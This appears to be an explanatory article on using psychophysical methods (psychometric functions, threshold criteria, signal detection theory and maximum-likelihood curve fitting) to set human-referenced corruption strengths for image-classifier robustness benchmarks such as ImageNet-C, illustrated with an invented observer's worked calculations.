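# Setting image corruption strength at human thresholds: constant stimuli, staircases and QUEST

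## Corruption severity levels and the psychometric function

An image corruption benchmark measures how well image classifiers cope with poor pictures. It consists of test photographs damaged in controlled ways, such as with noise, blur, fog or compression, and its makers must choose how strong each kind of damage should be. ImageNet-C, the most prominent of these benchmarks, uses five strengths for each kind, numbered 1 to 5. Strengths can also be chosen using psychophysics, the measurement of how perception depends on a physical stimulus. Experimenters test people to find a threshold, which is either the strength at which people name the pictured object correctly at an agreed rate or the strength at which they just notice the damage. Experimenters can look for the threshold with a fixed list of strengths (the method of constant stimuli), with a staircase that moves the strength up or down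 after every few answers, or with a Bayesian procedure such as QUEST, which updates an estimate of the threshold after every answer. A benchmark could then replace "level 3 noise" with something like "the noise at which people still name three photographs in four correctly".

Corruption strength, written c, is the physical parameter of a corruption, such as the standard deviation of the noise. A severity level is the number a benchmark assigns to one fixed strength.

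### How ImageNet-C sets its levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. They programmed 15 types of corruption: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four of weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital ones (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severity levels, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. Researchers should train a classifier on clean images and use the corrupted ones only for testing.

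A severity level fixes the corruption program's settings, but part of each corruption can still be random; every fog cloud, for example, is unique. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a photograph with Gaussian noise also has slight compression artifacts. Experimenters calibrating the benchmark on people should therefore show them the saved files, or at least images compressed in the same way.

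To add Gaussian noise, the program scales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, adds to each a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c, and clips results outside the range to 0 or 1. The five values of c are 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, according to YAMLE, a Python package that contains an adapted copy of the published code. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) independently confirms these values, reporting that noise generated with them matched the ImageNet-C images exactly on the paper's measure. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, the weakest setting has a standard deviation of about 20 levels and the strongest about 97. At c = 0.38, roughly 19% of the draws push a mid-grey pixel out of range, so clipping makes the noise in the finished picture somewhat weaker than its nominal strength.

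Other corruptions have no single parameter that sets their strength. The snow program takes seven parameters: the mean and spread of a layer of random values, a magnification for the flakes, a cut-off below which values in the layer are removed, two settings for motion blur, and the weight of the original photograph when it is blended with a whitened copy. Four of the seven are listed here beside the noise values.

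| Severity level | Gaussian noise: standard deviation | Snow: mean of layer | Snow: magnification | Snow: cut-off | Snow: weight of original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

From one severity level to the next, the snow's magnification goes down, up, up again and down. Snow has no single strength parameter that an experimenter could increase until people fail. Before measuring a threshold, the experimenter has to define a strength scale by choosing a path through the seven parameters along which the image plausibly gets worse.

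Hendrycks and Dietterich say very little about how they chose these settings. They use five levels because corruptions "can manifest themselves at varying intensities", and in an appendix showing a frog under five strengths of impulse noise, they describe the range as running "from negligible to pulverizing". They give no rule for the spacing and report no test in which people looked at the images, although they open the paper by contrasting robust human vision with classifiers. Each Gaussian noise value is about one and a half times the last, but they don't explain why. The YAMLE code departs from this pattern for images of 32 pixels or less, using 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, so level 5 on a small image is weaker noise than level 2 on a full-sized one.

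A benchmark can also go beyond those five values. *ConwayNet* (2026) keeps the ImageNet-C noise program and adds 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.20 to the Gaussian series.

The same level number can also correspond to different amounts of damage. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the difference between clean and damaged images at every level, using three standard formulas for image similarity. The ImageNet-C levels were unevenly spaced on these measures, and for some corruption types the measured damage hardly rose, or changed irregularly, from one level to the next. Becker and colleagues present the measurements as descriptive and warn against using them as a proxy for how hard an image is to recognise.

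An attempt to set levels using two such formulas seems to support that warning. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) introduces six sensor faults and tunes their five levels on 500 images per dataset, so that the measured similarity to the clean image falls in the same range as for ImageNet-C. At level 5 the new corruptions were still often harsher than the existing ones, and the paper concludes that levels are comparable within a corruption type but do not represent equal difficulty across types.

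### AlexNet as the yardstick

Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that their corruption types differed in difficulty (fog, they note, often hides an object more than brightness does), and they dealt with it in the scoring. For each corruption type they compute a corruption error:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

E₁ to E₅ are the error rates of the classifier under test at the five severity levels, and A₁ to A₅ are those of AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012. The paper reports the ratio as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption type. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these percentages over the 15 types.

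ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network than AlexNet, has a corruption error of 80 for Gaussian noise and 57 for brightness. AlexNet's error rate, averaged over the five levels, is 88.6% for Gaussian noise and 56.5% for brightness, which implies that ResNet-50 gets about 71% of the noisy images wrong and about 32% of the brightened ones. ResNet-50's raw error rates differ by a factor of 2.2, but its corruption errors differ by a factor of only 1.4 because they are divided by AlexNet's error rates, which are also higher for noise.

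A second score, the relative corruption error, subtracts each network's error on clean images to isolate the loss that the corruption causes. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 loses about 47 percentage points of accuracy and AlexNet about 45, which gives ResNet-50 a relative score of 104. Averaged over all corruption types, its relative score is 105, while its ordinary mCE is 76.7. By these scores, the newer ResNet-50 is more accurate than AlexNet on both clean and corrupted images but no more robust to corruption.

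Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet as the baseline but write that "Any baseline will do". The choice doesn't affect how classifiers rank within one corruption type, because all their errors are divided by the same number, but it can affect how they rank on mCE. Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes a percentage point of error on brightness, where AlexNet does best, add about 1.6 times as much to mCE as a point on impulse noise, where it errs on 92.3% of images. A different baseline would weight the corruption types differently, so two classifiers with different strengths could change places.

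The more basic limit is that the formula uses a model, AlexNet, to measure how hard a corruption is. If AlexNet happens to do badly on a corruption that people barely notice, the formula counts that corruption as hard. The adjustment also changes only the score, not the images. Because it adds up the errors at all five levels before dividing, it can't correct a level that is too weak to matter or one that leaves nothing to see.

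### When nobody can recognise the picture

ImageNet-C keeps the clean photograph's label at every corruption strength, so a classifier that answers anything but "frog" for a noisy photograph of a frog has made an error. This is sensible as long as the frog is still visible. If the noise is so strong that nobody could recognise the animal, the label still correctly describes what was photographed, but a wrong answer is no longer clear evidence of a failure of recognition. A right answer also becomes hard to interpret, because the classifier may be better than people at recognising objects through noise, or it may be using remaining colour statistics that are more typical of a pond than of a frog.

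*SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering the internal representations of vision models, leaves out ImageNet-C's level 5 because the damage often hides the target object and makes classification impractical. The paper bases this decision on how the example images look, the same kind of judgement that was presumably used to set the levels.

Unrecognisable images also distort the corruption error, because they pull every score towards 100 and shrink the differences between models. If a classifier errs on 40% of images at each of levels 1 to 4, where AlexNet errs on 80%, its corruption error over those levels is 50. If level 5 is so destructive that both networks get every image wrong, the summed error rates over all five levels are 2.6 and 4.2, and the classifier's score rises to 62.

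AlexNet's error rates cannot be used to locate the strength at which this begins, since a high rate may come from a ruined picture or a weak network. Image-similarity formulas don't locate it either. The 2020 quality-metric paper used such a formula to convert every ImageNet-C corruption into an equivalent amount of Gaussian noise, trying 40 standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.60 and keeping the nearest match. That puts all the corruption types on one scale, but finding out how much Gaussian noise people can take still requires testing people. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 7,718 participants on 14 corruption types in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*.

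### Accuracy as a function of strength

Suppose an observer (a person who takes part in a perception experiment) sees one photograph at a time, with some amount of noise, and must pick the object's name from a fixed list of 16. This is a forced choice: "don't know" is not on the list. At low strengths the observer is nearly always right, and at very high ones is guessing. The psychometric function is the curve that joins these two ends. It gives the probability p of a correct answer at each corruption strength c:

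p(c) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) exp(−(c/α)^β)

The exponential term is 1 for a clean image and sinks towards 0 as c grows. Everything else stretches and places that fall.

The chance rate γ is the floor of the curve, the accuracy of pure guessing. Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function I*, a standard reference on fitting these curves, sets γ in forced-choice tasks to one divided by the number of alternatives. With 16 alternatives here, γ is 1/16, or 6.25%.

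The lapse rate λ lowers the ceiling of the psychometric function to 1 − λ, because people sometimes blink or press the wrong key even when the image is clean. Wichmann and Hill give the example of a two-choice experiment with blocks of 50 trials, in which the observer blinks on the last trial of the easiest block and then guesses wrong. Accuracy in that block drops from 100% to 98%. If the fit assumes λ = 0, this nearly halves the fitted slope, from 1.045 to 0.560, because a curve with a ceiling of 100% can only fit an error on an easy trial by becoming shallower. With λ free to vary, the slope is 1.062. In a corruption experiment, the easy trials are the ones with almost clean photographs, so a lapse on one of those can flatten the fitted curve in this way if λ is left out.

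The scale α sets where accuracy falls along the strength axis. At c = α the exponential term equals 1/e, about 0.37, so accuracy has fallen 63% of the way from ceiling to floor. In general, α is not the point of 50% or 75% accuracy, though readers often take it for one of these. Palamedes Toolbox's *The Weibull Family of Psychometric Functions*, a guide from a curve-fitting software package, gives the same 63% for the rising form of the function and notes that the closely related Quick function describes the same curve with a different definition of α. Two laboratories can therefore report different values of α for the same data.

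The last parameter, β, sets the slope: the larger it is, the more abruptly accuracy falls around α. May and Solomon (2013), in *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, point out that the term "slope" is strictly correct only when strength is plotted on a logarithmic axis. On that axis, changing α shifts the curve sideways and changing β compresses or stretches it. On a linear axis, changing β also alters the curve's shape.

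The exponential form goes back to Waloddi Weibull's general-purpose statistical distribution. May and Solomon trace its spread in vision research to Quick, a later author who was apparently unaware of Weibull's work. They add that the theory behind Quick's choice has since made predictions that turned out to be false, and that researchers keep the function because it is familiar, fits well and is built into QUEST. So there is no theoretical reason why accuracy in naming noisy photographs must follow this curve, though it is flexible and has the right limits at both ends.

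The psychometric function requires a corruption strength c that is zero for an undamaged image and increases with damage. The standard deviation of Gaussian noise meets both requirements. The ImageNet-C parameter for shot noise does not, because it falls from 60 at level 1 to 3 at level 5, but its reciprocal would work. The square root of the reciprocal would also work, since raising c to a power rescales β without changing the fitted accuracies.

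### The inverse, and an invented observer

To find a threshold one reads the curve the other way, from an accuracy to a strength. Subtract γ from both sides, divide by (1 − γ − λ), take logarithms and then the root of order β:

c = α [ln((1 − γ − λ)/(p − γ))]^(1/β)

The formula has a positive solution only when the accuracy p is between the floor γ and the ceiling 1 − λ. It does not determine p, and different choices give considerably different solutions.

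For example, an invented observer who names photographs with Gaussian noise, choosing from 16 possible names, might have γ = 1/16 = 0.0625, λ = 0.02, α = 0.45 and β = 2. The lapse rate, λ, is ordinary (Wichmann and Hill allow up to 0.06 before they suspect that something went wrong). The value of β lies between those that May and Solomon give for two tasks with faint patterns, about 3 for detecting contrast and about 1.4 for comparing contrasts. Those tasks differ from naming objects, so this shows only that β = 2 isn't outlandish.

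Take c = 0.18, the noise of ImageNet-C's level 3. Then c/α = 0.18/0.45 = 0.4, its square is 0.16, and exp(−0.16) = 0.852. The factor in front is 1 − 0.0625 − 0.02 = 0.9175. So

p(0.18) = 0.0625 + 0.9175 × 0.852 = 0.844,

and the invented observer names about 84% of the photographs correctly. At c = 0.45, where the strength equals α, the figure is 40%. Had β been 4 instead of 2, accuracy would still be 40% at 0.45 but 96% at 0.18: a longer plateau and then a steeper drop.

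To work from accuracy back to c, suppose the chosen accuracy is 75%. Then (1 − γ − λ)/(p − γ) = 0.9175/0.6875 = 1.335, its natural logarithm is 0.289, the square root of that is 0.537, and c = 0.45 × 0.537 = 0.242. The invented observer's 75% threshold is therefore between levels 3 and 4 of the benchmark, closer to 4.

### Curves that rise in the textbooks

Almost all writing on psychometric functions describes a rising curve, because the stimulus in the classic experiments is a signal, such as a faint pattern or a quiet tone, and a stronger signal makes the task easier. Wichmann and Hill write the general form as γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x), where x is the intensity of the signal and F rises from 0 to 1. For the Weibull function, F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/α)^β). Stronger corruption makes the task harder, so 1 − F replaces F. Zero strength is then the easiest condition instead of the hardest, and the threshold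 is the strongest corruption people can tolerate at a given accuracy instead of the weakest signal they need. Procedural rules also reverse, so "after a correct answer, make the stimulus weaker" becomes "after a correct answer, make the corruption stronger".

Software that expects a rising curve needs some care. The tempting fix is to feed it 1/c as if that were a signal, but this fits a different curve, because the Weibull function is lopsided and its mirror image is not another Weibull function. Counting errors instead of correct answers works exactly. The error rate is

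1 − p(c) = λ + (1 − γ − λ)(1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)),

which is the textbook formula with γ and λ in each other's places. For the invented observer, the program's "guess rate" is then 0.02 and its "lapse rate" is 0.0625. The second number is just over the limit of 0.06 that Wichmann and Hill place on lapses, so a program with that limit built in would refuse the correct value until the user raised it.

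## Choosing the performance level that defines the threshold

To read a threshold off the psychometric function, the experimenter first has to choose an accuracy level. The experimenter also has to choose the task, because people usually notice noise in a photograph at much lower strengths than those that stop them from naming what the photograph shows. The task and the accuracy level together make up the threshold criterion. Four criteria make sense for a corruption benchmark, and they support quite different claims about a classifier that fails.

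### Four criteria and the claims they support

A detection criterion sets the mildest corruption, at which people can just tell a corrupted photograph from a clean one. If a classifier changes its answer below this detection threshold, it is reacting to a difference that people can't see. This is useful to know but has little bearing on most of ImageNet-C, where almost everyone would notice the fog or snow.

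An experimenter can instead look for the corruption strength at which people's naming accuracy first falls below its level on clean photographs. Up to that strength, corruption does not reduce people's accuracy, so any accuracy a classifier loses is a shortfall compared with people.

Defining the threshold by a fixed accuracy, such as 75% correct naming, supports the claim that different corruptions are equally hard for people. If a benchmark uses noise and blur at their 75% thresholds, a classifier that does well on the noisy images but not the blurred ones has a weakness that people don't share.

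The upper limit for corruption strength is the level at which people's naming accuracy falls to chance. Above that level, a wrong answer is no longer an error by human standards, even if some models can still classify the images.

### Asking people whether they see the damage

In a yes/no detection task, observers see one photograph at a time, some clean and some corrupted, and say whether each is corrupted. Their answers depend on how well they see the noise and how sure they want to be before saying yes. Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022), in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations*, describe this response bias: some people report a signal when they are barely certain, and others only when they are very certain. The bias is probably worse with photographs, because many clean ones are a little grainy or soft, and observers will differ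 in how much of that they accept as normal.

Signal detection theory separates the two influences. It treats each look at a photograph as producing an internal impression of damage that varies randomly, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Corruption raises the average impression by an amount d′ ("d-prime"), which measures the observer's sensitivity. The observer says yes when the impression exceeds a private cut-off k, so

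P(yes) = 1 − Φ(k − d′),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For clean photographs d′ is 0, so the rate of false alarms (saying yes to a clean photograph) reveals k.

*Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the effect with three yes/no curves that share one sensitivity function but have false-alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% and 40%. By the formula, a corruption with d′ = 1 would get a yes on 17%, 39% and 77% of trials. If an experimenter defined the threshold as 50% yes answers, the d′ at threshold would be 1.96 for the most cautious observer and 0.25 for the least cautious, an almost eightfold difference between two equally sensitive observers.

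A forced-choice detection task avoids most of this but needs more trials. The experimenter shows two or more copies of the same photograph, only one of them corrupted, and the observer must pick the corrupted one. Being quick to report corruption doesn't improve an observer's score, because they must always choose exactly one copy. With two copies, an observer with a d′ of 1 picks correctly about 76% of the time, regardless of the cut-off they would have used for yes and no. *Two choices good, four choices better*, a study of depth perception in children, notes that observers can still favour one position or time interval, but that this has a negligible effect on the threshold.

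Yes/no tasks still work if the experimenter includes enough clean photographs to estimate the false-alarm rate and calculates d′. Lesmes and colleagues define the threshold as the strength at which d′ = 1. They found that yes/no and forced-choice thresholds defined this way agreed closely when the same people did both tasks.

The forced-choice version also gives observers a clean copy to compare with, which people looking at a benchmark image normally don't have. Its threshold is therefore the level of damage that people can only just detect with the original beside it, which is probably milder than what they would notice unprompted.

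### Detection thresholds for noise, blur and JPEG artefacts

*HDR-VDP-2* (Mantiuk, Kim and colleagues) presents a computer model that predicts whether people will see a difference between two images. One of the data sets used to test it, HDR-VDP's *Distortions in complex images*, contains 25 measured detection thresholds for distortions in four real photographs: seven for white noise, four for JPEG artefacts, three for the blur that comes from enlarging a small image, and eleven for striped patterns called gratings. The experimenters confined each distortion to a small region, such as a forehead or a patch of sky.

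Observers saw four versions side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the distorted one. They sat about 90 cm from a screon which 60 pixels covered one degree of the visual field. At that scale, a photograph 224 pixels wide, a common input size for classifiers, would span less than four degrees. The threshold was the strength at which observers chose correctly 66% of the time, against a chance rate of 25%. The procedure was the same as for a companion set of gratings on plain backgrounds. For that set, five observers took part and QUEST picked the strengths over 20 to 30 trials per threshold. Mantiuk and colleagues used four alternatives rather than two because lucky guesses are rarer with four and the estimates settled faster.

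They plot the thresholds as luminance contrast, which is the change in luminance divided by the background luminance. This puts noise, blur and JPEG artefacts on one scale, but benchmark makers would still have to convert each value into a setting in their own corruption program. Most ImageNet-C corruptions cover the whole picture, and larger patterns are easier to detect, so whole-picture noise would probably have a lower threshold than the same noise on a forehead.

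The experiment also shows that a formula can be a poor substitute for observers. On the photographs, the model's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 5.3 decibels, a factor of about 1.8 in contrast, even after Mantiuk and colleagues had adjusted the model's overall sensitivity to the data set. Two older models did worse, at about 7 decibels, or a factor of 2.2. For the gratings on plain backgrounds, the error was only 1.9 decibels, a factor of 1.2. Part of the difficulty is that texture hides damage. In a further test with gratings laid over a portrait, fine stripes were harder to see than coarse ones on a smooth part of the picture but easier to see on a heavily textured part.

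### Where people's accuracy begins to fall

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used unimpaired recognition as the criterion. They wanted a reliability requirement for vision systems in cars and other safety-critical machines: if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's. To make this requirement testable, they had to find out how much change people tolerate.

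They used eight kinds of transformation, including Gaussian noise, defocus blur, frost and JPEG compression. For each, they drew 1,000 pairs of an original ImageNet photograph and a transformed copy. About 2,000 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk took part in this experiment and a smaller one with another image collection. Participants saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a mask of visual noise, and answered "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, which gave 40,000 answers on transformed photographs and 40,000 on originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

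Hu and colleagues measured corruption strength by visual change, because the same program setting can affect two photographs differently. Extra brightness, for example, hurts a bright picture but may help a dark one. They calculated visual change as 1 minus visual information fidelity, an image-similarity formula, and set it to 0 for changes that people can't see or that improve the picture. They sorted the image pairs by visual change, smoothed the results, and used a statistical test to set one limit where accuracy dropped significantly below its level on the originals. They set a second limit where people's answers matched their answers to the originals less often than they did for nearly unchanged copies, whether or not those answers were correct.

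| Transformation (ImageNet photographs) | Limit for unchanged accuracy | Limit for unchanged answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB (colour change) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the paper's running text has 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

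The criterion makes a large difference in the contrast row, where the same people, looking at the same photographs, tolerated a visual change of 0.77 by one definition and 0.28 by the other. This can happen because accuracy stays constant when some answers change from right to wrong and about as many others change from wrong to right.

The brightness changes in ImageNet-C exceeded these limits on what people could tolerate, while its Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost stayed within them. This is good evidence that the hand-picked ranges are inconsistent with one another on this criterion. It doesn't show that people can name objects in level 5 noise, because spotting a car is far easier than choosing among 16 names, let alone 1,000. The limits also depend on the pictures. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry photographs, the accuracy limit for JPEG compression was 0.60 instead of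 0.94.

Response bias can also shift the measured threshold, because "car or not car" is a yes/no question about a single picture, even though participants must choose one of two answers. Someone who says "not car" whenever the image is unclear will get every unclear car wrong and every other unclear picture right. If half the unclear pictures are cars, that person scores 50% on them, even if a different cut-off for answering "car" would have produced a better score.

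Defining the limit by statistical significance has a more general weakness, because the result then depends on how much data the experimenter collects. The invented observer from the previous section names 98% of clean photographs correctly. With 100 answers at each noise strength, accuracy has to drop to 94% before the decline is significant at the usual 5% level, which happens at c = 0.095. With 10,000 answers from the same observer, a drop to just under 97.8% is enough, which happens at about c = 0.02. An experimenter can avoid this by fixing the tolerated loss in advance. A loss of three percentage points, to 95%, puts this observer's limit at c = 0.082, almost exactly ImageNet-C's level 1.

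Statistical uncertainty can also make the requirement hard for a classifier to meet. None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met it with 95% confidence. For ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, the estimated accuracy was 99.1% and the required accuracy was 99.5%. That gap is smaller than its standard error, so the data don't show whether the model fell short.

### Thresholds at 90%, 75%, 50% and chance

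With a fixed accuracy, the amount of data affects the precision of the threshold but not its definition. For the invented observer (γ = 0.0625, λ = 0.02, α = 0.45, β = 2), the 90% threshold follows from the inverse formula:

c = 0.45 × √ln(0.9175/0.8375) = 0.45 × √0.0912 = 0.136.

The threshold was 0.242 at 75% accuracy, and the same method gives 0.387 at 50%. The 50% threshold is 2.8 times the 90% threshold, a difference of at least two steps on ImageNet-C's severity scale. The 90% threshold lies between levels 2 and 3, and the 50% threshold is just above level 5. Whether level 3 noise is "too strong for people" therefore depends on the accuracy chosen to define the threshold.

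The curve approaches chance, γ, without ever reaching it, so an experimenter who uses chance as the criterion again needs a margin. The invented observer comes within five percentage points of chance at c = 0.77 and within one point at c = 0.96. Both values are more than double the 0.38 of ImageNet-C's level 5, so the benchmark's noise never comes close to making photographs unrecognisable for this observer. Other corruption types could well behave differently. Criteria near either end of the curve also take more trials to estimate precisely.

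### Why 75% correct depends on the number of answers

With two possible answers, a score of 75% is halfway between chance and perfection, but with 16 it is much closer to perfection. The usual correction for guessing assumes that an observer truly recognises a share P* of the images and guesses blindly on the rest, getting a fraction γ of those right by luck. The observed accuracy is then

P = P* + (1 − P*)γ,

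and solving for P* gives

P* = (P − γ)/(1 − γ).

When P is 75%, P* is 50% with two alternatives and 73% with 16. The HDR-VDP measurements used a 66% criterion with four alternatives, which corresponds to a P* of 55%.

Suppose the invented observer did a two-answer task with the same α, β and λ, so that only γ changed, to 0.5. The 75% threshold would be 0.363 instead of 0.242. The noise could be half as strong again, and the observer would still score 75%, purely because more of the guesses succeed. To get back to 0.242, the experimenter would have to demand 86% correct in the two-answer task. (The correction formula gives 87%, because it ignores lapses.)

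Some experimenters adjust the criterion to the number of possible answers. *Spatiotemporal integration of visual stimuli*, a study related to artificial retinas, set the threshold at 62.5% correct for four answers and 75% for two, both equal to 50% after correction for guessing. With 16 answers, the equivalent is 53%. If benchmark makers took "75% correct" from two-answer experiments and applied it to naming, their corruptions would be milder than the criterion implies in those experiments.

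The correction removes the expected benefit of blind guessing, but people's guesses are seldom blind. An observer who can see an animal in the noise, but not which one, might choose among four animals and be right a quarter of the time rather than one time in 16. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of how nearby objects make a target harder to recognise, points out that calling P* the "true" proportion correct makes sense for yes/no tasks but not for identification. The study applies the correction anyway because, with the Weibull curve, doing so removes all dependence on γ and allows comparison of experiments with different numbers of choices.

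The correction also does not make two tasks equally difficult. Telling a car from a dog requires less detail than telling a wolf from a husky, even though both tasks have two possible answers. Readers can interpret a threshold only if they know which answers the observers could choose from.

### Two corruptions that match at one point

Even with the same task, the same answers and the same accuracy, one threshold doesn't make two corruptions equivalent. Imagine that the invented observer meets two further corruptions, also invented, with the same γ and λ and the same 75% threshold. Accuracy falls gradually for one of them (β = 1.5) and steeply for the other (β = 4). Fixing the 75% threshold means that the exponent in the psychometric function must equal ln(0.9175/0.6875) = 0.2886 there. At r times the threshold strength it is r^β times as large, so

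p = 0.0625 + 0.9175 × exp(−0.2886 × r^β).

At r = 1.5, r^β is 1.84 for the gradual corruption and 5.06 for the steep one.

| Strength relative to the 75% threshold | Accuracy with β = 1.5 | Accuracy with β = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 89% | 96% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 28% |
| 2 | 47% | 7% |

If a benchmark used these four strengths as its levels, the observer would average 68% on the gradual corruption and 52% on the steep one, even though the two match exactly at one level. At twice the threshold strength, the observer still names almost half the photographs correctly under the gradual corruption but is close to guessing under the steep one.

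Both slopes are plausible. Mantiuk and colleagues give 3.5 as the commonly reported slope for detection, the Bouma study uses 2.3 for its recognition task, and May and Solomon's figure for comparing contrasts was about 1.4. Because these values come from different tasks, they don't show how much β varies between corruptions when people name photographs, but they make it risky to assume that β is constant.

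A benchmark therefore needs either several thresholds per corruption or one threshold and a slope. Wichmann and Hill describe the second kind of summary as normal practice in psychophysics: one or more thresholds, plus the rate at which performance changes. If the Weibull curve is right and γ and λ are known, the two options carry the same information. Writing L for ln((1 − γ − λ)/(p − γ)), the slope follows from the thresholds c₁ and c₂ at two accuracies:

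β = ln(L₂/L₁) / ln(c₂/c₁).

For the invented observer's original noise, L is 0.0912 at 90% and 0.7406 at 50%. The logarithm of their ratio is 2.094, and the logarithm of 0.387/0.136 is 1.047 (using the unrounded thresholds). Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives the correct β of 2.

Strasburger (2001), in *Converting between measures of slope of the psychometric function*, notes that a known slope lets researchers compare thresholds from studies that used different performance levels. Because studies measure slope in many different ways, the paper also supplies conversion formulas. In corruption benchmarks, β also changes when c is raised to a power. For noise, β is twice as large if c is the standard deviation instead of the variance. A difference in β between noise and blur therefore partly reflects how c was defined for each.

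Measuring several thresholds avoids that problem, because people correctly name 75% of the photographs at the 75% threshold, whatever units the program uses. For the invented observer to drop from 90% to 50% correct, the strength of the gradual corruption would have to increase 4-fold, and that of the steep one only 1.7-fold.

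## The method of constant stimuli and curve fitting

The most direct way to find a threshold is to measure accuracy at several corruption strengths and fit the psychometric function to the results. In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter chooses the strengths before the first trial and does not change them in response to the observer's answers. The observer sees photographs at these strengths in random order, and the experimenter counts the correct answers at each strength. A program then finds the curve that best fits the counts, and the inverse formula gives the threshold from the fitted curve. Each observer should see each photograph only once, because someone who has seen the clean version may name a corrupted one from memory.

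Suppose the invented observer names 50 photographs at each of six noise strengths, 300 in all. The counts below are also invented. The last two columns give the accuracies predicted by two candidate curves, both with β = 2 and λ = 0.02.

| Noise strength c | Correct out of 50 | Accuracy | Curve with α = 0.45 | Curve with α = 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 49 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 47 | 94% | 94% | 92% |
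| 0.2 | 40 | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 34 | 68% | 65% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 23 | 46% | 48% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22% | 22% | 16% |

### Maximum likelihood

The curve with α = 0.45 is visibly closer to the counts, and the likelihood expresses how much closer. Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function*, build it up trial by trial. If a candidate curve is right, a correct answer at strength c has probability p(c) and a wrong one has probability 1 − p(c). Multiplying these probabilities over all the trials gives the likelihood of the curve. The product is extremely small, so programs work with its logarithm. For k correct answers out of n at each strength, the log-likelihood is

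ℓ = Σ [k ln p(c) + (n − k) ln(1 − p(c))],

plus a constant that is the same for every curve. For the invented counts, ℓ is −133.6 with α = 0.45 and −135.6 with α = 0.40. The unrounded difference is 1.94, and e^1.94 is about 7, so the first curve makes these counts seven times as probable as the second.

Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the parameters that maximize ℓ. Here, after rounding, they are α = 0.45, β = 2.0 and λ = 0.02, which give a 75% threshold of 0.242. The counts were made up to lie near the curve, so these estimates match the observer's true parameters more closely than they would with real data.

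The log-likelihood gives more weight to some data points than to others. With 50 trials, an observed accuracy has a standard error of 7 percentage points when the true accuracy is 48%, but only 2 percentage points when it is 98%. Missing the observed accuracy by five percentage points therefore lowers the log-likelihood much more for clean photographs than for those in the middle of the range.

### One wrong answer in 300

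That extra weight is why a lapse can distort the fit so much. In the Wichmann and Hill example from the first section, one blink in 300 trials nearly halved the fitted slope because the fit assumed a lapse rate of zero.

The logarithm explains the collapse. According to the curve fitted before the blink, an error on the easiest stimulus has a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵. A single such error lowers the log-likelihood by 33, so almost any other curve is better. With the ceiling still at 100%, β falls from 4.4 to 2.2. A lapse rate of 0.014 accounts for the error just as well and leaves the rest of the curve almost unchanged. The threshold suffers much less than the slope, moving by about 6%. (This assumes that α after the blink is 1.604. The paper prints 2.604, which is inconsistent with the slope it reports.)

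Wichmann and Hill then simulated 672,000 data sets to see whether this matters in ordinary experiments. When simulated observers lapsed but the fitted curve didn't allow for lapses, the estimated slope was up to 30% too low. Collecting more data narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing the bias, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% interval. Fixing the lapse rate at a small number such as 0.02 worked only if the observer's real rate was within about 0.01 of it. Estimating the lapse rate within bounds gave essentially unbiased results with 480 or more trials, though 120 trials were too few for some choices of strengths.

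A corruption experiment may need a higher upper bound on the lapse rate than the 0.06 that Wichmann and Hill chose for trained observers looking at simple patterns. People can also fail on a clean photograph because it has a wrong label or shows the object from an odd angle, and the fit will count those errors as lapses. Too low a bound distorts the curve in the same way as fixing the rate at zero. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, found this in real experiments on visual contrast. Their new program and an older one differed by more than 20% on 63 data sets. In 45 of these, the observer's lapse rate was well above the older program's limit of 5%, so that program fitted too shallow a curve.

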